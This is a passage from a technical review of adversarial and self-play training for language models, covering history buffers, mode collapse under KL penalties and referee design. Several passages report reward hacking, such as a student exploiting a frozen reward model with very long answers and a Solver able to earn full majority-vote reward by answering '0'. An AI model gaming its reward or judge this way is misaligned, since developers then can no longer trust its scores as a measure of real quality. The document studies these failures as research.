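Here wᵢ is a parameter of the discriminator and w̄ᵢ is a weighted average of its earlier values. The weight Sᵢ adds up the squared gradients of the discriminator's loss with respect to wᵢ, so it is large for parameters to which the loss was sensitive. Older contributions are discounted, because otherwise the penalty would keep the discriminator close to its poor early versions. In the setting that worked best on the eight clusters, they shrank by 1 per cent every ten iterations, so a state from 1,000 iterations earlier counted about a third as much as the latest one.

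On the eight clusters, the penalty reduced a symmetric version of the KL divergence from 19.6 to 11.9, averaged over ten runs. A simpler penalty, which protected all parameters equally, reduced it to 13.3. On small photographs, the Fréchet distance of a basic GAN fell from 41.4 to 34.8, but two GANs that already used other stabilising techniques improved by less than two points. Forgetting was therefore probably only part of what limited them.

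Liang and colleagues also tested textGAN, a language GAN, on image captions. BLEU-4 rose from 0.567 to 0.594, but Self-BLEU-4 also rose, from 0.317 to 0.388, which means the generated captions became less varied. Without a temperature sweep, this result can't show that less forgetting improved the text generator.

### Keeping old samples

A more direct remedy is to keep showing the discriminator old output. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, trained a network to make computer-generated images look like photographs. They noticed that a discriminator trained only on the latest images could make training diverge, and that artefacts it had stopped detecting could reappear. They reasoned that an image from any stage of training is still fake, so the discriminator should learn to reject all of them.

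Their history buffer stores a fixed number of past images. Half the generated images in each discriminator batch come from the current network and half from the buffer. After each iteration, new images replace a random selection of the stored ones. Liang and colleagues objected that a buffer takes up memory and halves the number of current samples the discriminator sees. For text, both drawbacks are modest, since stored answers take up little space.

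A buffer helps only if the discriminator can reject old and new faults at the same time. In the Dirac-GAN, a buffer would make training worse. If it contains earlier positive numbers and the generator now produces negative ones, the two halves of the batch push ψ in opposite directions. The discriminator then reacts later to each change in the generator, and the spiral widens even with infinitely small steps.

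### How RARO trains a model to reason

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, tested a history buffer with language models. Their method, RARO, needs questions and expert answers, but not expert reasoning or a program to check answers. The model writes hidden reasoning before each answer, so training it directly by maximum likelihood is impractical.

Cai and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward that would make an expert's behaviour close to optimal. Their derivation starts with maximum likelihood and ends with a game much like a GAN. Below, p(y) is the distribution of expert answers to a question, and q₀(y) is the distribution of the original model's answers.

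1. Suppose the model trains on a score f(y), with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from q₀. As in the derivation of SPIN, the best possible model is q∗(y) = q₀(y) · exp[f(y)/β] / Z.
2. Choose the parameters φ of the score so that q∗ gives expert answers the highest possible likelihood. The logarithm of q∗(y) is log q₀(y) + f(y)/β − log Z, and only the last two terms depend on φ.
3. The derivative of log Z is an average over the model's own answers, so the gradient of the likelihood is (1/β) · [Σ p(y) ∇f(y) − Σ q∗(y) ∇f(y)]. Following it raises the scores of expert answers and lowers those of the model's answers.
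4. Computing q∗ would require training the model to the optimum for every score, so use the current model's answers instead.
5. Let a second language model, the critic, label each answer "expert" or "policy", and define f(y) as the probability of the label "expert". The gradient in step 3 is then a policy gradient for a critic that earns 1 for each correct label and 0 for each wrong one.

The model receives a reward of 1 when the critic labels its answer "expert". GRPO can train both the model and the critic, and the critic can write out its reasoning before it gives a label. The derivation supports the idea that a discriminator can replace maximum likelihood when the reasoning is hidden. However, because of the approximation in step 4, the equivalence holds only if the model stays close to its best response to the critic.

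In practice, a critic that saw one answer at a time gave unstable rewards. Cai and colleagues explain that such a critic has nothing to compare the answer with, and that its judgments are no better than chance once the model's answers approach the expert's. They therefore give the critic an expert answer and a model answer to the same question and have it label one as better or the two as tied. The derivation doesn't cover this pairwise comparison.

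For mathematics, the critic receives a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward whenever the critic is less than 55 per cent certain. The model receives 1 if the critic prefers its answer and 0.6 for a tie. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie about 70 per cent of the time.

The same language model acts as both answerer and critic under different prompts, which saves memory and lets both sets of samples share a batch. Half the pairs the critic judges come from the current model, and half come from a buffer of all its past answers. The critic writes a fresh judgment of each old pair. Cai and colleagues also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward don't turn into full-sized updates.

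### RARO's results

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals 24. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems. For poetry, they used about 40,000 published poems as expert answers and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each and compare new poems with the originals. The table shows accuracy on DeepMath and, for poetry, the percentage of comparisons that a model's poem won.

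| Method | DeepMath 1.5B | DeepMath 3B | DeepMath 7B | Poetry 1.5B | Poetry 3B | Poetry 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| Three rounds of DPO (best round) | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Reward from the model's own probabilities | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
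| RARO | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 7.8 | 17.2 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 | – | – | – |

Supervised fine-tuning is a weak baseline on DeepMath. It trained the models to answer without reasoning, and the 7B model ended up worse than it started. A fairer comparison is the method that rewards the model according to the probability it assigns to the expert answer after writing its reasoning. This method has much the same goal as RARO but no critic, and at 7B it scored 8.2 points lower. The DPO baseline, which resembles SPIN because it ranks the expert answer above the model's own in every pair, did even worse.

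On Countdown, a 1.5B model solved 54.4 per cent of problems when trained with RARO, 40.7 per cent with supervised fine-tuning and 57.7 per cent with a verifier. The RARO model learned to try combinations, reject them and start again, although the expert answers contained no such search. When Cai and colleagues let it reason for 4,096 tokens instead of the 2,048 used in training, it solved 61.3 per cent.

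The mathematical tasks suit this kind of critic because it can often work out which answer is right when the model's final answer differs from the expert's, and has no basis for preferring either when they match. Comparing the two answers therefore comes close to checking for correctness and leaves the critic little opportunity to reward style. In principle, a program could compare the final answers directly.

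The method was tested on poetry, where no such check exists. The improvement is large, but it was measured on 256 prompts with GPT-5 as the only judge, and GPT-5 may favour qualities that human readers of poetry would not.

The critic was also useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7B model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and let the critic pick one through a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy from 57.8 per cent with one answer to 68.4 per cent. But RARO needed more training steps than reinforcement learning with a verifier, and each DeepMath step took 32 per cent longer.

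### What happened without the buffer

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from the 1.5B version on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Observed effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3 | Steady improvement |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4 | – |
| No tie option | 38.6 | – |
| Critic judges single answers | 36.9 | The model's reward varies much more |
| Critic gives no reasoning | 35.9 | The critic always declares a tie |
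| No buffer of past answers | 35.4 | The critic's reward oscillates, then training collapses |

Removing the buffer hurt performance the most, lowering accuracy to the level of supervised fine-tuning. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward began to swing sharply. Eventually the critic rated every pair a tie, so every answer received the same reward and learning stopped.

In their appendix, Cai and colleagues attribute this to cycling, in which the model moves through a fixed set of strategies for exploiting the critic and returns to each one after the critic can no longer recognise it. With the buffer, the critic keeps training on every strategy discovered so far. The explanation fits the GAN experiments well, and the comparison isolates the buffer's effect.

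This explanation is still partly an inference from the reward curve. Oscillating rewards show that the balance between the players shifts back and forth, but not that the same tricks return. Shared weights may also add to the problem, since updates that improve the answers can overwrite what the critic has learned. The standard error of each accuracy is about 1.9 points and covers only the choice of test questions, not differences between training runs. The drop in accuracy without the buffer is large enough to take seriously, but the drop with separate models could easily be chance.

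The method was less sensitive to the size of its rewards. Validation accuracy stayed between 40.7 and 42.0 per cent as the critic's reward for a tie varied from 0.52 to 0.60.

The buffer did not prevent all oscillation. While the 7B model learned to write poetry, both players' rewards rose and fell, and so did the validation score, though it trended upward. Cai and colleagues compare this with GAN discriminators that fix on temporary features of the generator's output. They also suggest that the oscillation may be harmless, because many styles of poem can be equally good and the critic's preference may shift among them without any real fault returning.

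### Persistent negatives in distillation

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), from researchers at Meta and the University of Missouri, added a similar buffer to GAD. GAD trains a student against a discriminator that compares the student's answers with a teacher's. The paper first proves what the best possible discriminator learns from the Bradley–Terry loss.

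Take two possible answers to a prompt, a and b, and let p be the teacher's distribution and q the distribution of student answers that the discriminator trains on. The teacher gives a and the student b with probability p(a)q(b), and the reverse happens with probability p(b)q(a). If d is the score of a minus the score of b, these two cases contribute

p(a)q(b) · log(1 + e^(−d)) + p(b)q(a) · log(1 + e^d)

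to the loss. The minimum lies at

d = log[p(a)/q(a)] − log[p(b)/q(b)]

The same holds for every pair of answers, so the ideal score is log[p(y)/q(y)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This is the logit of the ideal GAN discriminator up to that constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. The theorem assumes that the teacher and student both give every answer a nonzero probability and that the discriminator can represent any score.

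The score depends on q, so a developer can change the reward by changing which student answers the discriminator receives. In the earlier example, the teacher gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the student reverses these probabilities. The ideal reward is log 16, or 2.77, higher for A than for B. Suppose half the student answers in the batch now come from a pool of older ones that contains A and B equally often. The discriminator then receives student answers that are A with probability 0.35 and B with probability 0.65, and the gap in reward falls to 2.01.

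GRPO would cancel this particular change because its normalisation removes the scale of the scores. Old answers affect the update only when they change the order or relative spacing of three or more scores. In the next example, which is invented, the student used to give a wrong answer often but has just switched to refusing. Half the discriminator's batch comes from the pool.

| Answer | Teacher | Current student | Pool | Ideal reward without the pool | Ideal reward with the pool |
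|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.98 | +0.98 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.40 | +2.30 | −0.72 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.30 | −1.93 | −1.60 |

Without the pool, the wrong answer earns the highest reward because the student now gives it less often than the teacher does. Even an ideal discriminator that has forgotten nothing would reward the student for returning to it. If the student's updates are small, the reward falls as the wrong answer becomes more common again, and the student can settle at the right mixture. Large updates can return the student to the old fault. With the pool, the correct answer earns the highest reward.

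The pool also biases the reward. Suppose the student reaches the teacher's proportions of 0.8 and 0.2 while the pool still contains A and B equally often. The gap in reward between A and B should now be zero, but the old answers keep it at 0.77, which pushes the student past the target until the pool reflects its newer answers. The paper proves that pooling makes the reward more accurate if it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds, but it assumes this condition holds without measuring it.

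### How much persistent negatives helped

In the experiments, half of each discriminator batch came from a pool of 4,096 old comparisons, each with its prompt, teacher answer and student answer. These took the place of new comparisons in the batch, so the discriminator did the same amount of training as in GAD. The student still trained only on its current answers. Ye and colleagues had collected the teacher answers from GPT-5-Chat.

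Three open models judged the answers to four sets of questions. The table shows averages over the four sets, where 50 means equal to the reference answer.

| Student | Judge | Supervised distillation | GAD | GAD with persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
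| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Persistent negatives improved on GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average and led in all 24 combinations of student, judge and question set. These comparisons share prompts and reference answers, so, as the paper notes, they aren't 24 independent tests. Each method was trained with three random seeds per student, too few to estimate precisely how much results vary between runs.

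These results also weaken the evidence for GAD itself. With the Qwen student, GAD's average lead over supervised distillation was only 0.5 points under one judge and 0.1 under another. The second judge scored GAD slightly lower than supervised distillation on two of the four question sets. Ye and colleagues had reported a lead of 1.6 points for the same student on LMSYS questions, but they had also used their judge to choose the checkpoint, which may account for some of the difference. GAD's lead was larger with the Llama student, at 1.1 to 2.4 points.

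The discriminator's accuracy was steadier with the pool. The paper tested it before each of 748 updates, on fresh answers from the current student. In one run, the standard deviation of the accuracy over time fell from 0.087 to 0.068, and the number of dips below chance fell from six to one. During a dip, the discriminator prefers the student's answer to the teacher's in most pairs, so the student has found something that the discriminator overrates. But even six dips in 748 tests is few, and mean accuracy was about 0.9 with or without the pool.

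The pool also changed the student's reward. When the final discriminators from the two methods scored the same groups of answers, their rank correlation averaged 0.80. They ranked most pairs of answers the same way but some differently, so GRPO would have produced different updates.

The improvement may not have come from preventing cycling. By the paper's count, the pool holds comparisons from only 16 steps, so if a fault disappeared for 50 steps, the pool would no longer contain examples of it. RARO's buffer, by contrast, keeps every past answer. Persistent negatives may therefore work mainly by averaging out short-term changes in the student's output.

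GAD also completed its training without a buffer, while RARO collapsed when Cai and colleagues removed its buffer. Cycling is therefore a risk for a referee that trains alongside a language model, but it is not inevitable. The two systems differ in too many ways to tell why only RARO needed a buffer. GAD's discriminator is a separate network that learns from labelled pairs, and its student starts with a round of supervised training. RARO's critic learns from rewards for its own verdicts and shares its weights with the model it judges.

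Liang and colleagues' test with generated digits could help settle the question. A developer would save the student's answers at regular intervals and measure the current discriminator's accuracy on each saved set. If accuracy fell on an old set and the student then started producing similar answers again, that would be direct evidence of cycling.

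## Mode collapse and the loss of diversity

A generator that cycles produces only a few kinds of output at any one time, although it may produce many over a training run. Mode collapse can also be permanent, and it can happen when the scorer never changes. Papers on language models use "mode collapse" for several problems that need different remedies.

### Three ways to lose diversity

Suppose a large collection of human answers to "Suggest a present for a friend" contains ten kinds of present. A model can lose diversity in three ways:

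- Whole kinds are missing. The model suggests many different books and plants but never a concert ticket.
- Word choice has low entropy. The model can suggest all ten kinds, but it favours the most probable words so strongly that the rarer kinds hardly ever appear.
- The same content appears in varied wording. The model suggests a scented candle in a hundred different sentences.

A developer can tell these apart as follows:

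1. Sample many answers at a temperature of 1, sort them by content, and count the kinds.
2. If there are fewer kinds than in the human answers, raise the temperature and count again. If the missing kinds return while the answers still make sense, the problem was low entropy. If the answers turn into nonsense first, the model has lost those kinds, at least for this prompt.
3. Measure how much the wording varies, for instance with Self-BLEU. Varied wording with few kinds means that the model is rewording the same content.

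Step 2 uses the temperature sweep that Caccia and colleagues proposed for language GANs. The entropy of these models often dropped during adversarial training. Caccia and colleagues also argued that raising the temperature during training would be counterproductive, because the model can adapt to the higher temperature and end up with lower entropy when sampled normally.

### Why a fixed scorer favours one output

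A generator's expected score can't exceed the highest score of any single output. If output A scores 0.51 and output B scores 0.49, producing both equally often gives an average score of 0.50, and producing only A gives 0.51. In a GAN, the discriminator's next update lowers A's score because A has become too common. With a fixed scorer, only an added term, such as an entropy reward or a KL penalty, counteracts the collapse onto A.

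The order of play matters for the same reason. In the usual GAN game (min over G, max over D), the generator commits to a distribution first and the discriminator responds to it, so the generator has to match the data. If the order is reversed, the game becomes

max over D, min over G: V(D, G)

and the generator responds to fixed scores by producing only the highest-scoring output. The discriminator's best defence is to score everything 1/2. Every generator then gets the same result, including one that repeats a single output. Both games have the value −log 4, but only the first forces the generator to match the data.

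Goodfellow suggested that this difference might cause mode collapse, since GAN training alternates small steps and follows neither order exactly. He noted that collapse was common in practice but rarely complete.

### Remedies for GANs

Minibatch discrimination lets the discriminator compare samples with one another. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) explains that when collapse is near, a discriminator that judges samples separately may push many similar samples in similar directions, so nothing drives them apart. According to *A Survey on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), the discriminator computes learned features for each sample, converts the distance d between each pair of samples' features to e^(−d), sums each sample's values over the batch, and appends the sum to that sample's features.

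The sum over the other three samples is 3 when all four are identical, but only 0.41 when they are all at distance 2 from one another. The discriminator can learn that unusually high sums indicate generated data. Goodfellow reported that this reduced mode collapse on small photographs enough that other defects, such as wrong numbers of body parts and faulty perspective, became more obvious. Progressive GAN later used a simpler statistic, the average standard deviation of each feature across the batch. *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) describes this statistic as equally effective without extra trainable parameters.

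Unrolled GANs, introduced in 2016, simulate the discriminator's next few updates before each generator step and train the generator against the result. The generator therefore gains less from repeating a high-scoring output, because the simulated updates lower that output's score. In a test on data from eight clusters arranged in a circle, an ordinary GAN cycled between clusters, while an unrolled GAN covered all eight. The simulated updates make each generator step require more computation.

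PacGAN (2017) gives the discriminator several samples at once, all real or all generated. Suppose real data contain ten equally common kinds. One generator misses two kinds and produces the other eight equally often. Another produces all ten, five with a probability of 0.06 each and five with a probability of 0.14 each. An ideal discriminator given one sample at a time is right 60 per cent of the time against either generator. Given two at a time, it is right 68 per cent of the time against the first and 62 per cent against the second. Packing samples together therefore makes missing kinds easier to detect than uneven proportions. On a test with 1,000 combinations of handwritten digits, packing two samples was enough for the generator to produce all 1,000.

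Minibatch discrimination and PacGAN need several real examples to show how varied the output should be. GAD has only one teacher answer per prompt, so its discriminator could not learn from the data whether eight student answers to that prompt are too similar.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning of language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, q₀. With a fixed reward r(y) for each answer y, training maximises

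J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β · KL(q ‖ q₀)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The best q has the form that the derivations of SPIN and RARO used without proof:

q∗(y) = q₀(y) · exp[r(y)/β] / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log q∗(y) − β log q₀(y) + β log Z. In J, the terms containing q₀ cancel, which leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q∗)

Z doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q = q∗. The distribution q∗ is therefore the unique optimum. The odds between two answers a and b are

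q∗(a)/q∗(b) = [q₀(a)/q₀(b)] · exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β]

The table applies this formula to two answers that are equally likely under the original model and whose rewards differ by 0.1.

| β | Odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer | Its share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | practically 100% |

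GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a common setting for the strength of the KL penalty. At that strength, an error of 0.1 in a reward model's score is enough to effectively eliminate an equally good answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse in the sense that every answer keeps a probability above zero. That guarantee still allows a model to give an answer only once in 22,000 attempts, which is too rare for most purposes.

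Even a model with unlimited capacity and perfect training would converge to q∗, so this narrowing has a different cause from the one in GAD's toy experiment, where a small model tends to pick a few peaks because it can't represent them all. GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the arguments of the KL penalty gives a different optimum, which can also concentrate on a single answer.

When two answers have the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the original model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across a range of penalties and random starting points, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model favoured.

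The formula doesn't fully explain this result unless the original model hardly ever produced the other number. Some of the collapse may come from the training updates themselves. Suppose the model produces 1 with probability 0.5, 2 with probability 0.3, and an invalid answer with probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.8. A policy gradient changes each output's logit in proportion to its probability times its reward above the average, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for 1 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for 2. So 1 becomes more likely relative to 2, although both earn the same reward.

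### Changing the reward to keep good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy adjusts the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold. Let z be the good answer in the batch that the original model considers most probable. Every good answer y then receives

r(z) + β · [log q₀(z) − log q₀(y)]

Less familiar answers therefore get a bonus. Substituting this reward into the formula for q∗ cancels q₀(y) and makes all good answers equally probable. On the two-number task, many runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often.

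They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chatbot prompts with a reward model as the referee. The table gives results on creative questions. The separate reward model was not used in training, and the last column counts answers that differ in content.

| Model | Separate reward model | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
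| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| Adjusted reward, KL(q ‖ q₀) | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| Adjusted reward, KL(q₀ ‖ q) | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

GRPO made the wording more varied but the meaning less varied, as happens when the same content is reworded. With an n-gram measure alone, diversity would have appeared to improve. The changes are small, however. The count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so GRPO's 3.96 is indistinguishable from the original 4.01. The adjusted reward did not restore semantic diversity, so whether it helped depends on which measure one trusts.

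*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the objective rather than to a lack of exploration. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. If training treats the result as a fixed weight, the update becomes Σ r(y) ∇ log q(y), as in maximum-likelihood training on data in which each outcome appears in proportion to its reward. Two outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would then have probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47. The KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and only keeps the model close to the original.

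### Preference for typical answers

A reward model can narrow the output even further if it has learned a preference for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model the reward as

r(y) = true quality + α log q₀(y)

plus noise, where α measures the bias towards text that the original model finds probable. With this reward, the optimum becomes

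q∗(y) ∝ q₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp[true quality/β]

An exponent above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature over whole answers. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. If two jokes are equally good but the original model is twice as likely to produce one as the other, the odds become 104 to 1.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers from a preference dataset. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating but could differ in their overall helpfulness rating. Answers that were more probable under a base model tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, with α at 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. This is good evidence of an association, but more probable answers may also be clearer or better organised, and so actually more helpful. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log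 probability of the whole answer, so the odds of 104 to 1 are only an illustration.

The proposed remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. The table shows semantic diversity as a percentage, averaged over several models.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
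| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found little or no benefit from adding probabilities. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8 per cent for a plain list and 87.2 per cent for a list with probabilities. An 8B Llama model's coverage was 92.4 per cent for a plain list and 93.8 per cent with probabilities.

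These results still show that training made many of the missing kinds unlikely under the usual prompt but did not remove them entirely, since a different prompt can bring them back. A count based on a single prompt therefore overstates what a model has lost.

Loss of diversity is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers were more varied than the target data, and that supervised fine-tuning could bring diversity closer to the target whether it started too low or too high. But the paper agrees that even a perfectly estimated reward can pass on annotators' typicality bias, because collecting more preferences doesn't change what annotators prefer.

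### Repeated questions in self-play

A Challenger in self-play can also collapse and generate the same few kinds of question. In R-Zero, a 2025 system for mathematics, the Solver answers each question several times. If s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is min(s, 1 − s), which is highest when s is one half. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty when questions in the same batch have similar wording, as measured by BLEU.

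In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds and used GPT-4o to check whether new questions were equivalent to earlier ones. The share of repeated questions rose from 71 to 84 per cent, even though the penalty for similar wording fell. The 4B Solver's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 per cent by the third round, then fell to 42.9 per cent by the fifth.

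The penalty covered only the current batch, so the Challenger could repeat questions from earlier batches, much like a GAN that cycles between modes. It also compared only wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counted as different from one about cars and wheels, although the same procedure solves both.

R-Diverse adds a memory of all earlier valid questions and penalises similarity to them. It also translates each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names and compares the programs, which is a practical way to sort mathematical questions by content. Repeats fell from 59 to 53 per cent over the five rounds. Accuracy reached 52.6 per cent, compared with 49.6 per cent without the memory and 50.5 per cent without the program comparison. Stories or advice would need another method, because they don't translate naturally into programs.

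*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that most of R-Zero's collapse happened between the first and second rounds. Self-BLEU stayed flat, so it did not reveal the collapse. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different question types, and the Challenger's entropy both levelled off early.

Their remedy blocks a random 15 or 25 per cent of the vocabulary in each batch, except for words needed for formatting. The Challenger can't rely on a fixed template because some of its words may be blocked in the next batch. This added about 15 effective question types. An 8B Solver's average accuracy on six tests rose from 39.4 to 43.8 per cent with 25 per cent of the Challenger's vocabulary blocked. A 4B Solver improved from 38.3 to 39.3 per cent with 15 per cent blocked but dropped to 36.5 per cent with 25 per cent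 blocked. Raising the Challenger's temperature to 1.5 or more failed because the Challenger could no longer produce enough valid questions.

Self-play may also stop improving because the Challenger's answers become less accurate. In Dineen and colleagues' runs, the share that were correct fell from 56–81 per cent in the first round to 32–39 per cent in the last, with or without the remedy. To separate this problem from repetition, they kept only questions whose answers GPT-5-mini had confirmed and trained a new 4B model on them. The model scored 41.3 per cent when trained on the more varied questions and 38.2 per cent when trained on R-Zero's. This suggests that variety helps even when the answers are right, although part of the difference comes from small competition tests where a few questions can change the score considerably.

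Majority voting creates a further risk for the Solver. If the reward depends only on agreement with its own most common answer, the Solver can get the maximum reward by answering "0" to every question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) therefore leaves the final answer out of both the policy gradient and the KL penalty, so that training acts only on the reasoning. It proves that, with this change, if the model forces agreement by collapsing its reasoning, the KL penalty grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length.

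### When narrowing helps

For a question with one right answer, a model should concentrate on that answer. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B student in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, using a fixed teacher that scored every token by its log probability. The student's single-attempt accuracy on competition problems rose from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent. Training made correct answers more frequent but did not make new problems solvable, since the original student could also solve every problem that the trained student had solved, with up to 1,024 attempts on disputed problems.

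Responses can also narrow towards bad answers. In a run with a different teacher and student, responses again became more alike, but 99.4 per cent of them reached the length limit and 38 per cent were severely repetitive. None of the teacher's own answers were severely repetitive. Measuring diversity alone would not show which of the two runs had succeeded.

A narrower range of outputs does harm when several answers are useful, as in creative writing or the simulation of a population. It also makes a model worse at writing training questions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics questions and trained Qwen3-4B on them. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy fell from 40.7 to 34.5 per cent when GPT-4.1 wrote the questions one at a time, but rose to 45.5 per cent when it wrote lists of questions with probabilities.

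Even in mathematics, there can be several routes to the right answer. A model that keeps only the most reliable route may do better on the first attempt but gain less from further attempts. Whether this is a loss depends on how many attempts the user can make and whether a program can pick out the correct answer.

### A different failure from the one in GANs

Mode collapse has a different cause under a fixed referee than in a GAN. A GAN at equilibrium reproduces all the variety in its data, so collapse means that training has failed to reach equilibrium. Under a fixed reward and a weak KL penalty, the optimal model can itself produce little variety, and better training then brings the model closer to that optimum. A stronger penalty or a different reward could help, but unrolling would not, because a fixed referee has no future updates to anticipate.

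Models can lose diversity even when the reward doesn't come from a learned referee. Dineen and colleagues trained a 4B model on school mathematics with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. Its entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10 within 100 steps. Blocking 5 per cent of the vocabulary kept entropy 3.8 times higher at the end of training, with similar accuracy.

GAD and RARO are closer to GANs because their referees keep learning from reference data. If a student overuses one kind of answer, the discriminator can lower its score, but the correction may come too late. R-Zero lies in between. As the Solver masters a type of question, its answers become more consistent and the Challenger earns a lower reward for asking that type. But the Solver's answers to an ill-posed question may never agree, so the Challenger can keep earning a high reward for asking such questions. R-Zero also has no reference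 data to show how varied the questions should be.

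## Referees that have no real examples to compare with

A GAN's discriminator compares the generator's output with reference data, so training has an end point, parity, at which the discriminator can't tell the two apart. Much open-ended self-play has no reference answers and so no such end point. The player does best by producing whatever its referee, a reward model or model judge, grades most highly. If the referee overrates some kind of bad answer, training moves the player towards it, and there are no real examples to correct the referee.

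The GAN precedent is therefore a weaker guide to these referees. Some GAN failures can't happen to them, but exploitation that a discriminator can often correct may become permanent.

### Four kinds of referee

| Referee | What it compares an answer with | Changes during training? | Optimum for the player | GAN failures that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | Reference data | Yes | Output that matches the reference data | All of them, though exploitation is often temporary |
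| Frozen reward model | Nothing; it applies preferences learned earlier | No | The highest-scoring answers, within any KL penalty | Mode collapse, exploitation |
| Prompted judge | Its instructions and its own knowledge | Only if it is also the model in training | The answers it grades most highly | Mode collapse, exploitation |
| Co-trained judge | Other answers produced during self-play | Yes | No fixed optimum | Forgetting and cycling, mode collapse, exploitation, overpowering |

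A referee's place in the table depends on how a developer uses it. When Ye and colleagues stopped training GAD's discriminator, it became a frozen reward model, and the student then exploited it with very long answers. RARO's critic writes out its reasoning like a prompted judge, but it works as a discriminator because it sees an expert answer next to the model's.

If an ideal discriminator gives real and generated samples equal scores, the two have the same distribution. But a judge with no real examples gives all answers equal scores once it accepts everything, which can happen while most of the answers are wrong.

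### Telling exploitation from other failures

In referee exploitation, the player's score rises but the true quality of its output does not, so detecting it requires a second measure of quality that was not used in training. In overpowering, the player's scores stay low. Mode collapse can leave quality intact, as when a model keeps writing the same good poem. A player can exploit a referee and collapse at the same time if it finds one trick that works and uses it everywhere.

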